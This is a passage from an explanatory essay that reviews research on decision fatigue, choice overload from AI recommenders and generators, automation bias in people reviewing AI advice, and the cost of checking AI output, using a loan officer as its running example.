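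The figure of 22 overstates the evidence for no effect, though. A Bayes factor depends on what size of effect the researchers consider possible. Andersson and colleagues assumed such a wide range that even a ten-point shift would be unremarkable, on a scale with only five points. A hypothesis that allows for such large effects compares badly with "no effect" when the true effect is small. In the overlapping shifts, the tired nurses rated calls as more urgent by 0.07 of a point, which would have been significant in a conventional one-sided test (*p* of about 0.03).

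The range of plausible effects is a better guide. For urgency in the overlapping shifts, it runs from about zero to 0.10 standard deviations. The study aimed to detect an effect of 0.20, twice the top of that range. A long shift therefore had at most a slight effect on these nurses' average ratings. But the average could stay the same if tired nurses overrated some callers and underrated others, and nobody checked which ratings were right. The researchers also did not ask the nurses how tired they felt, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls, when nurses may sometimes have been doing paperwork. Software guided the nurses through each caller's symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady.

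The Scottish and Swedish results conflict less than they seem to. In both countries, the amount of work since the start of the shift made little or no difference. The results differ on breaks, but the Swedish total of over 230,000 calls is not a reason to favour the Swedish result, because the sample for that question is about the same size as the Scottish one.

### Doctors and bank officers

A large sample cannot make up for a poor measure of fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) analysed two million visits by Israeli soldiers to 317 doctors, by time of day. Doctors gave sick leave in 12.4 per cent of visits at eight in the morning and 8.0 per cent at four in the afternoon. They sent 2.3 per cent of soldiers to the emergency department at eight and 3.0 per cent at noon, then 2.4 per cent at one and 3.0 per cent at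 four.

Gutman and colleagues attribute these changes to decision fatigue, but their only evidence of fatigue was the hour of the visit. Soldiers who wake up ill probably go to the doctor early, which would explain the sick leave without any fatigue. The researchers also examined antibiotics for respiratory infections and X-rays for back pain, because earlier work suggested that both were sensitive to fatigue, but neither showed a consistent trend over the day.

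The 30 credit officers in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) are the people most like the loan officer. They decided whether customers who were struggling to repay could have easier terms, and handled an average of 46 requests a day. The bank's algorithm had already dealt with most of the straightforward requests, so the officers got the harder ones. A typical request had a 36 per cent chance of approval before eleven in the morning and a 32 per cent chance between one and two. The chance recovered by mid-afternoon and fell again after five.

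Baer and Schnall had a record of what happened after the decisions, which the parole researchers lacked in 2011. They estimate that if the officers had decided every request as they did before eleven, 569 more requests would have been approved in the month and 32 more customers would have repaid, bringing in about $509,000. This assumes that approval itself made customers more likely to repay. But the officers may have approved customers who seemed more reliable in ways the bank did not record, and who would have repaid more often anyway. The bank also did not record when officers took breaks, so this study too uses time of day as a proxy for fatigue.

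Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, measured how much a doctor has on her mind at a given moment, using 76,001 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. For each patient, they predicted how much work the case would take from information the hospital had before a doctor got involved. They then added up the predictions for the other patients a doctor had been treating in the previous 90 minutes. Patients arrived unpredictably and the hospital assigned them to doctors more or less at random, so the same doctor could see similar patients under very different loads.

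Doctors seem to have put less thought into their decisions when their load was heavy. In the busiest fifth of moments, they ordered 19 per cent more common tests than in the quietest fifth and 16 per cent fewer rare ones, which are usually aimed at a particular diagnosis. They were also 28 per cent more likely to admit a patient to hospital when their load was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth. These extra patients were healthier than the patients doctors usually admit, so caution probably explains much of the increase.

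Handel and colleagues compared doctors at the same time of day and the same point in their shifts, so tiredness from a long shift is unlikely to explain the results. A doctor can be overloaded in the first hour of a shift and have little to do in the last. Similarly, if the loan officer gets 20 applications at once at nine in the morning, she may judge them less well than those she gets one at a time at four in the afternoon.

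### What should a rest break do?

Depletion is one explanation of why decisions change over a day, and motivation is another. Some psychologists think that mental effort feels unpleasant because it keeps people from other things they could be doing. A bored officer could still read the next file properly, but she is less willing to, so she relies on what she already expects of such applicants. The remaining candidates are scheduling, as in Glöckner's simulation, and the load of the moment. All four could produce the same curve, but they make different predictions about breaks:

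| Explanation | What a rest break should do | What else should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depletion | Restore the ability to decide carefully, more so if the break is long | Fewer decisions before the next break |
| Shifting motivation | Help if people return more willing to work | A change of task, or a reason to care about the next case, even without rest |
| Scheduling | Nothing, because the decisions were never worse | Nothing, but assigning cases at random would remove the pattern |
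| Load at the moment | Help only if colleagues take over the waiting cases | Spreading difficult cases more evenly |

The Scottish results fit depletion or motivation, since the nurses became less cautious again after a break. They are harder to explain by a resource that runs down over a whole shift, unless even a short break refills it completely. The Swedish results are evidence against any large benefit from breaks. The results for emergency doctors are the best evidence for an effect of load, and Handel and colleagues calculate that hospitals could reduce unnecessary tests and admissions without adding doctors by taking load into account when assigning patients.

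Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks for judges as a simple remedy. Such breaks would achieve little if scheduling caused most of the decline. If load is the problem, they could even do harm, because an officer who returns after 20 minutes to a longer queue has more to think about than when she left.

None of these researchers assigned breaks at random, which would be the most direct way to find out. A bank could do this fairly cheaply by randomizing its officers' break times and the order of their applications, and including some old applications whose outcomes it already knows. If officers judged the old applications better just after a break than just before, scheduling could not explain the difference. To separate depletion from motivation, the bank could give some officers a different kind of work for the same 20 minutes and see whether that helped as much as rest.

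## Do AI recommendations lighten the burden of choosing?

AI systems can reduce or increase the number of options a person has to choose from. A recruiter with 400 applicants can have software rank them and show her the top 15. Facebook's news feed does much the same. *The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) cites a 2015 report that the feed picked about 300 posts a day for each user out of roughly 1,500. Generative systems, which write text or make images on request, add options. A manager who would once have written one job advertisement can ask for ten drafts, and then she has to compare them.

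If large option sets overwhelm people, rankers should help and generators should hurt. Experiments give only partial support to either prediction.

### Long lists from ChatGPT

*Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with American adults. In the first two, people imagined they had asked ChatGPT for the most popular songs, saw a screenshot of its answer and rated it on seven-point scales. Average satisfaction rose from 4.32 with three songs to 4.86 with 30 in the first study, and from 4.74 with three songs to 5.17 with 60 in the second. In the second study, people shown more songs were also slightly more willing to buy one. The increases were small. In both studies, a test for a steady upward trend in satisfaction was significant, but a plain comparison of the groups was not.

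In the third study, 440 people imagined planning a trip to Kyoto and getting a list of sights from either ChatGPT or a friend who knew the city. They rated how much they intended to visit the places on the list:

| Source of the list | 3 sights | 20 sights | 70 sights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 4.84 | 5.05 | 5.28 |
| Friend | 5.64 | 5.80 | 5.24 |

People responded better to the friend's short lists than to ChatGPT's, but with 70 sights neither did noticeably better. The fourth study compared ChatGPT with a travel website. When the list grew from 10 sights to 60, ratings for the website fell from 5.16 to 4.36, while ratings for ChatGPT hardly changed (4.93 and 5.05). This suggests that people tolerate long lists from ChatGPT more than they like them. In the fifth study, people chose where to get suggestions and generally preferred ChatGPT, particularly when they wanted many.

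Kim and colleagues explain these results by perceived accuracy. People think ChatGPT tailors its answers to their requests, so a long list from it looks thorough, but a long list from a travel website probably includes many things that suit other travellers. In the song studies, people who saw longer lists tended to rate them as more accurate, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in satisfaction. But people gave both ratings in the same sitting, so they may have called a list accurate because they liked it. ChatGPT also had little to tailor, since nobody had typed their own request and the most popular songs are the same for everyone.

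A more serious limitation is that participants did not have to choose. People can enjoy a list of 60 songs without comparing them, and a longer list is more likely to contain one they would buy. By contrast, the shoppers in the jam study had to pick a jar or leave without one, and a recruiter with 60 candidates has to turn most of them down. Kim and colleagues also collected their data in February and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when long lists from it were still a novelty.

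### What people do with an easier choice

Recommenders are supposed to leave people with fewer or better options, which they can then compare more carefully. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, tested whether people use an easier choice in this way. Their participants, mostly university students, rated posters of films they had not seen and then repeatedly chose one film from a display of 6, 12, 16 or 24. They used no AI system, but they imitated two features of recommendation software:

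- **Filtering by preference (17 people).** Some displays contained only films the person had rated highly, and others only films the person had rated poorly.
- **Bookmarking (28 people).** People first marked the films they liked. Some displays drew on a pool built around these bookmarks, and others on films with the same ratings that the person had not marked.

An eye tracker recorded which posters people looked at, and scalp electrodes recorded how their brains responded to each one. Seo and colleagues judged each choice by comparing the person's rating of the chosen film with that of the highest-rated film on the screen.

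People decided faster when the choice was easier, taking 5.9 seconds instead of 7.4 in the first experiment and 5.5 instead of 6.3 in the second. They also looked at a smaller share of the posters (69 per cent against 81, and 69 against 77), and their brain responses to each poster peaked earlier, which Seo and colleagues interpret as less processing. Their choices were no better. Seo and colleagues call this effort conservation, meaning that when a task becomes easier, people put in less effort instead of comparing the options more carefully.

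There is fairly good evidence that people put in less effort, but weaker evidence about how well they choose. The best film in a larger display is likely to be better, so someone who always picked a film she had rated 9 out of 11 would seem to choose worse as the display grew. In the first experiment, the attractive films also varied more in their ratings, which left more room for a gap between the chosen film and the best one. The second experiment avoids this problem because both pools had the same ratings. People chose about equally well with and without bookmarks but took less time with them, which is a modest benefit.

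Bookmarking also did not shorten the list, since people saw up to 24 films either way. On average, they had bookmarked only 19 of the 48 films in the pool built around their bookmarks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about software that reduces 400 options to 15. The stakes were also low, since the only consequence of a choice was a short film review to watch afterwards.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which an AI agent limited their options. In the game, a fire spreads across a map of a forest, and the player puts out one burning square at a time. The AI agent scored every burning square, and the player could choose only among squares whose scores were close enough to the best one. By adjusting how close a score had to be, the researchers could leave the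 player with every option, just one, or any number in between.

With the best setting, players did about 30 per cent better than people who chose freely. Most of this gain probably came from the agent, which was much better at the game than the players were. But the players also did about 2 per cent better than the agent alone, so they contributed something by choosing among the squares it left them.

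Removing options seems to help when it removes mistakes that people would otherwise make. A player who can't tell which fires matter most benefits when the bad moves disappear, but someone choosing among 24 films she already wants to watch has few bad choices to avoid. The game is a simplified setting, though, and its players could not overrule the agent when it had removed the best move.

### Several answers instead of one

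When an AI system offers several answers, people have more to read, but they may also learn that the first answer was not the only reasonable one. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 48 people who had some training in statistics. One question in the study was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Analysts can defend different ways of answering it from the same data, and the nine analyses in the experiment found effects ranging from positive to negative.

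For one question, each participant saw a single analysis, which was always the highest or lowest of the nine. For another question, they saw either three analyses or all nine. The researchers measured how far people moved from their original belief towards the extreme result, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. People moved about 0.28 less when they saw several analyses. They also spent over two minutes longer on the results and found the task harder. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to have little further effect, but this comparison is very uncertain because each group had so few people.

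The extra options in this experiment increased the burden on participants but reduced their reliance on a misleading result. Participants rarely thought of specific alternative analyses, so a single answer would have spared them the work by leaving them unaware that there was anything to decide. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of showing more options, because a single answer in ordinary use would not always be the most extreme one.

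More variety on the screen does not necessarily lead to more varied choices. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people grids of eight posters. The grids were laid out like the output of an image generator, but the researchers had made the posters by hand. When the posters ranged from very plain to very busy, people chose one of the middle two as their favourite 56 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. When the posters were all similar, the figure was 34 per cent.

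Chen and Jiao conclude that variety pushes people towards the middle, but their comparison is unfair. In the similar sets, four of the eight posters were in the middle of the range but only two counted as middle choices, so the other two could draw choices away from them. The 56 per cent is more informative, though people may have thought the moderate posters were better designs.

### Who arranges the options?

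Behavioural scientists call the way someone presents a choice its choice architecture. A common technique is to set a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Mills and Sætra cite research on European countries that treat people as organ donors unless they object, where about 98 or 99 per cent of people remain donors.

AI products use defaults too. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to avoid offering too many options, to list the most likely one first and, where it makes sense, to preselect it so that people can finish "without reading through every option". According to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), most commercial AI writing tools let people accept a whole batch of suggestions at once. Such designs save work, but whoever sets the order and the default has already made part of the decision.

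Mills and Sætra describe choice architects as selecting whichever presentation of options they expect to serve a goal best, and argue that software can make this selection separately for each person. They call such software an autonomous choice architect. In their example, a restaurant company uses an AI system to choose the menu each customer sees in an app, to increase long-term profit. Nobody at the company picks the menu for any particular customer, and nobody can explain why she got that one.

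They think the company's staff are still responsible because, behind what they call a "veil of complexity", people programmed the system, decided where to use it, told it what to maximize, chose which parts of the menu it could change, and shaped the data it learned from. This is a good reason to expect an explanation from the staff. It is less clear that we can blame them for a particular menu they could not have predicted, which is the problem Matthias raised.

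### A shortlist of 15

Unlike a default, a shortlist removes the other options from view. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and 20 of them are suitable. An AI system shortlists 15. The recruiter reads those 15 applications carefully and decides on each, but the company rejects everyone else without anyone reading their applications.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the shortlist | 9 | 6 | 15 |
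| Rejected unseen | 11 | 374 | 385 |
| All applicants | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The system has made the recruiter's work much easier. Her shortlist of 15 includes nine suitable people, while 15 applications picked at random would include less than one on average. But the system left out 11 of the 20 suitable applicants, and she can't find them by reading the shortlist more carefully. If her manager checked her decisions on the 15, they might all look excellent.

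The list left out 11 of the 20 suitable people for two reasons. It had only 15 places, so even a perfect system would have left out five of them. Whoever set the length of the list can be held responsible for those five. The other six were left out because the system wrongly ranked six unsuitable people above them. The people who chose the system's criteria and data, or who decided that it was good enough to use, can be held responsible for those six.

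Large option sets can be a problem for software too. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested language models on questions with one correct option, in tasks such as medical diagnosis, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the number of options rose from five to 160. Some decline is unsurprising, because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. Still, a system that chooses well among 20 applicants may do worse with 400.

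The recruiter can answer for her decisions on the 15 because she read their applications and could have decided differently. She is less able to answer for the other 385. She may be allowed to open their files, but reading them at three minutes each would take more than 19 hours, so this gives her little control over most of the rejections. She also can't tell a rejected applicant why the system ranked him below the 15.

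She can't plead complete ignorance, though. If she read 35 randomly chosen rejected applications, which would take less than two hours, she would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one suitable person. If she had the time and authority to do this and never did, it is fair to hold her responsible for not knowing that the system was missing good applicants. If her employer gave her neither, the employer should be held responsible instead.

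The hiring decision was AI-assisted for the 15 people on the shortlist, because a person chose the new employee from among them. For the other 385, it was fully automated, although the company may call the whole process AI-assisted and the rejection letters may carry the recruiter's name.

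## Do people check less once an AI system has given an answer?

The recruiter could not find the suitable applicants her AI system had left out, however carefully she read its shortlist. The loan officer is in a better position because she can open the plumber's file with one click when she sees the word "decline", but she may still not do so.

Automation bias, or relying on a system instead of checking for oneself, can lead to errors of commission and omission. The officer makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong recommendation, as she did with the plumber. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the bank's software normally flags suspicious payslips but fails to flag a forged one. The officer approves the loan without looking at the payslips, which she would have read without the software.

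*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the idea that people check less once a system has given an answer comes from aviation research. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed more of the events it failed to announce than people who had to watch the instruments themselves. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

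Recent experiments with language models mostly concern commission, since researchers can easily plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and people have to work out what the ball costs. The right answer is 5p, but 10p comes to mind first.

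In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. Shaw and Nave randomly chose 238 of them to have a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. A later experiment with 450 people had a similar design, but about half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. These are the percentages of questions people answered correctly:

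| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot for a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because it describes a general dependence and not only particular errors.

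The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway. People without a chatbot got about 54 questions in 100 wrong. If those who opened the chatbot would have done equally well alone, its wrong answers caused about 26 extra errors per 100 questions. Some people may also have thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, rather than accepting it without thinking. Still, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77 against 65 out of 100), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

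People who received a bonus and feedback rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. They also did much better on a question without AI, so part of the improvement came from trying harder. Even so, they scored 19 points lower with wrong advice than without AI. Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment doesn't show how much each one helped.

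Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments provides some evidence, though not very strong, against the claim that burdened people rely more on AI. They gave 485 people the chatbot and allowed about half of them only 30 seconds per question. The time limit made the task harder, lowering accuracy without AI from 47 to 33 per cent. But the hurried people opened the chatbot slightly less often than the others (for 50 per cent of questions against 54) and, when they did, followed its wrong answers about as often (72 per cent against 75). The evidence is limited because typing a question to a chatbot takes up much of the 30 seconds, whereas the loan officer already has the recommendation on her screen, and because being hurried for a few minutes is different from being tired.

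*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less likely to say they didn't know an answer when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. Because the researchers designed the questions so that the AI was almost always wrong, it remains unclear whether AI advice has as large an effect when it is usually right.

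### Doctors and planted errors

Doctors should be harder to mislead, because they can compare the advice with what they already know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The recommendations were sound in all six cases for half the doctors and contained serious errors in three cases for the other half.

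Three doctors marked the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants averaged 84.9 per cent with sound advice and 73.3 per cent with partly faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). Participants with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those with partly faulty advice.

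These averages probably understate the effect of the faulty advice on the altered cases, because the second group also had three sound recommendations. But every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT and had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice, or whether the course helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 doctors, in which accuracy ratings beside each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

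Other research does compare faulty advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy well below the baseline. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, report that bad AI predictions tend to make experts in a range of fields perform worse.

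Experienced doctors, however, do not always defer to an AI tool's mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's own department, describes a study in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions using an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when the tool was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when the tool was wrong, while medical students were more likely to defer to its mistakes.

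But the doctors also deferred more when they saw the tool's answer before forming their own view. This may help explain why the doctors in Pakistan did worse, since they could read ChatGPT's recommendation before thinking about the case. The loan officer, too, usually sees "decline" before forming a view.

### After a run of good advice

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarizes his own research on how people's reliance on AI systems changes with use. Systems built for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers instead of helping people deliberate, were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or accuracy figures, so it supports the direction of the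 effect but not its size.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, built up this sort of trust deliberately. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Beside each mammogram was a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

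| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. All the radiologists saw the ten good suggestions, so it is hard to tell how much those contributed to these errors. Ten right answers in a row also give people some reason to trust a system. If the radiologists expected the new product to be wrong once in 50 mammograms, they misjudged its accuracy as well as how carefully they needed to look.

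### When is checking worth the time?

The researchers in these experiments made the AI system wrong much more often than its users had reason to expect. It was wrong about half the time for Shaw and Nave's participants, in three cases out of six for the doctors with faulty advice, and in 30 per cent of the later mammograms. This makes errors easy to study, but it is little help in judging whether people check a sensible amount when a system is nearly always right. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is statistically better may be the best policy.

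Suppose that 2 per cent of the loan officer's recommendations are wrong and that each error she misses costs the bank £1,000. A proper check takes eight minutes, which costs £5 at £37.50 an hour, and catches 60 per cent of errors. On average, a check then saves:

0.02 × 0.60 × £1,000 = £12

The bank gains an average of £7 from each check, so the officer should read the files. If only 0.5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, a check saves an average of £3 but costs £5, so she should not read them. She should check when the error rate is above £5 ÷ (0.60 × £1,000), or about 0.83 per cent.

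Her interests differ from the bank's. Suppose she bears a tenth of the loss, through her bonus, but all the checking takes up her own time, because she has to stay late to finish the queue. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a check saves her £1.20. She has no selfish reason to check until more than 8.3 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. At error rates between 0.83 and 8.3 per cent, checking would help the bank but leave her worse off, so she could have reason to skip it even if she is neither tired nor biased.

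By the same reasoning, a more accurate system can let more errors through. If 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a check saves the bank £6, so a reviewer who weighs costs as the bank does will check, and 0.4 per cent of decisions will be wrong. If the bank reduces the system's error rate to 0.8 per cent, a check saves only £4.80, so the reviewer stops checking and all the errors get through. The bank still comes out ahead, because it saves more in time than it loses in errors. Harvard's D3 research institute warns executives that the combined performance of people and AI may not improve as much as the AI's accuracy, because people may stop paying attention.

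Whether a check is worth doing also depends on its cost. If a check took the officer 20 minutes, it would cost £12.50, which would not be worthwhile even at an error rate of 2 per cent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. They could be doing so because of automation bias, or because they have sensibly judged that checking isn't worth the cost.

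This calculation can justify checking fewer files, but it is a weak reason to check none, because an average error rate may hide large differences between applicants. Suppose the system is wrong about 0.5 per cent of applicants overall, but all of its errors concern the self-employed, who make up one applicant in ten. It is then wrong about 5 per cent of the self-employed, so each check on one of them saves £30 on average, while checking anyone else saves nothing. An officer who knew this would have checked the files of self-employed applicants, including the plumber's.

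The officer also needs to know the system's error rate, and she can't learn it if nobody checks the answers. If the rate rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent after a change to the software, an officer who had sensibly stopped reading files could not notice.

The £1,000 includes only the bank's loss. A wrongful refusal may lose the bank some interest but leave the plumber without the van he needs for work. If his loss counts, checking is worthwhile at a much lower error rate. An officer who checks as much as is best for her employer can therefore still be checking too little.

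### Rejecting good advice

The calculation so far assumes that a check never makes a decision worse, but an officer who checks can also overrule a correct recommendation. Suppose the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the officer overrules 1 per cent of the correct recommendations she checks, and each of these mistakes costs £1,000. They then cost an average of £9.80 per application checked, which reduces the benefit of a check from £12 to £2.20, less than the £5 it costs.

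People do sometimes reject good advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust and overrule algorithmic advice, even when people know the algorithm is more accurate, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a finding that it appeared in roughly 75 per cent of studies on the topic. It also appeared alongside over-reliance in Shaw and Nave's experiment on time pressure. People without a time limit who opened the chatbot followed 80 per cent of its right answers and 75 per cent of its wrong ones, so they rejected a fifth of the good advice and only slightly more of the bad.

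*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The typical score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, but the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with the model must have left much of its knowledge unused, although some may have asked it poor questions rather than rejected good answers.

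Doctors may also be less easily swayed by AI at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes from doctors who received a chatbot's assessments with notes from doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and the researchers took this as compelling evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted what the chatbot wrote. However, the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly written what they would have written anyway.

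*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Effect sizes are given as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people without it (0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.23). This loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between set options, as the loan officer does. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

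Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Automation bias cannot explain why people judging hotel reviews with AI recommendations were right 69 per cent of the time, when the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have matched the AI, so people must have rejected more right recommendations than they corrected wrong ones. Following wrong advice can stop a reviewer from improving on the AI, but she usually has to reject right advice to do worse than it. The same reasoning probably applies to much of the average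 loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was better than people alone, because in over 95 per cent of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

In a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found much the same pattern for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers also checked the AI agents' work only on a small scale. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably provides little evidence about the newest models.

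These averages make it hard to simply recommend that the loan officer check more. If the bank's system predicts repayment better than she does, overruling it on a hunch will probably make her decisions worse. She can improve on its predictions if she has information the system lacks, such as that a plumber earns less in summer, when fewer boilers break down. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation.

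Reviewers might also learn which recommendations to distrust. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the data from the 2024 review and found that human–AI combinations did better where people received explanations and learned how their decisions had turned out. This too is a correlation. The loan officer would get only part of the benefit, because she eventually finds out which approved borrowers failed to repay but never learns that the plumber, who didn't get a loan, would have repaid it.

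## What happens to human review when the cases keep coming?

Shaw and Nave's participants answered seven questions, and the doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases. The loan officer decides 60 applications a day. If people rely more on an AI system as they make more decisions, such short experiments would miss it.

The familiar explanation of why reviewers stop checking is that supervising AI tires people and that tired or hurried people check less. Either claim could be true without the other. An officer might read all 60 files properly and go home exhausted, or skip every file without being tired.

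### "AI brain fry"

The best-known evidence that supervising AI is tiring comes from researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, who surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) coined the term "AI brain fry" for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 per cent of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it. They described a buzzing feeling or mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

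The group with brain fry had at most about 208 people (14 per cent of 1,488). Search Engine Journal reports that they scored 33 per cent higher on decision fatigue than workers without it, 11 per cent higher on minor errors and 39 per cent higher on major errors. These scores are based on what workers said about themselves, not a count of their mistakes, so the last figure does not mean "39 percent more major errors", as The Decoder reports. "Decision fatigue" here refers to how tired of deciding the workers said they felt, which differs from its meaning for the judges and nurses. Nobody compared the workers' early decisions with their later ones.

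The results on oversight are closer to the loan officer's situation. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight said they put in 14 per cent more mental effort, and that they had 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) adds that fatigue was also higher among people whose workload AI had increased.

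AI seemed to help with burnout, which is emotional exhaustion from long-term stress at work. Workers who used it to replace routine tasks had burnout scores 15 per cent lower, but their mental fatigue was no lower. Brain fry differs from burnout in being a short-term strain on attention and memory. A loan officer whose software fills in her forms might therefore dislike her job less but still be mentally tired by four o'clock, particularly if she spends the time she saves on harder files.

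None of this shows that AI caused the fatigue, because the researchers surveyed everyone only once. Someone already exhausted may be overwhelmed by the same three tools that a rested colleague finds easy. Demanding jobs could also cause both heavy AI use and fatigue. Julie Bedard told Axios that she and her colleagues had seen brain fry in people "perceived as really high performers", who may well have been overworked before they had any AI tools. And a person in a bad mood may give gloomy answers about her fatigue, mistakes and plans to quit, which would make the three look connected.

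The question's wording makes this worse. The researchers asked workers whether they had ever had mental fatigue that "results from" excessive use or oversight of AI, so anyone who said yes had already decided what caused it. An officer with a headache after 60 files and a bad night's sleep can't know how much of it the software caused. To measure the software's effect, researchers could randomly give half of a bank's branches an AI system and ask officers in all the branches how tired they are before and after it is introduced.

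### Eight months at a technology company

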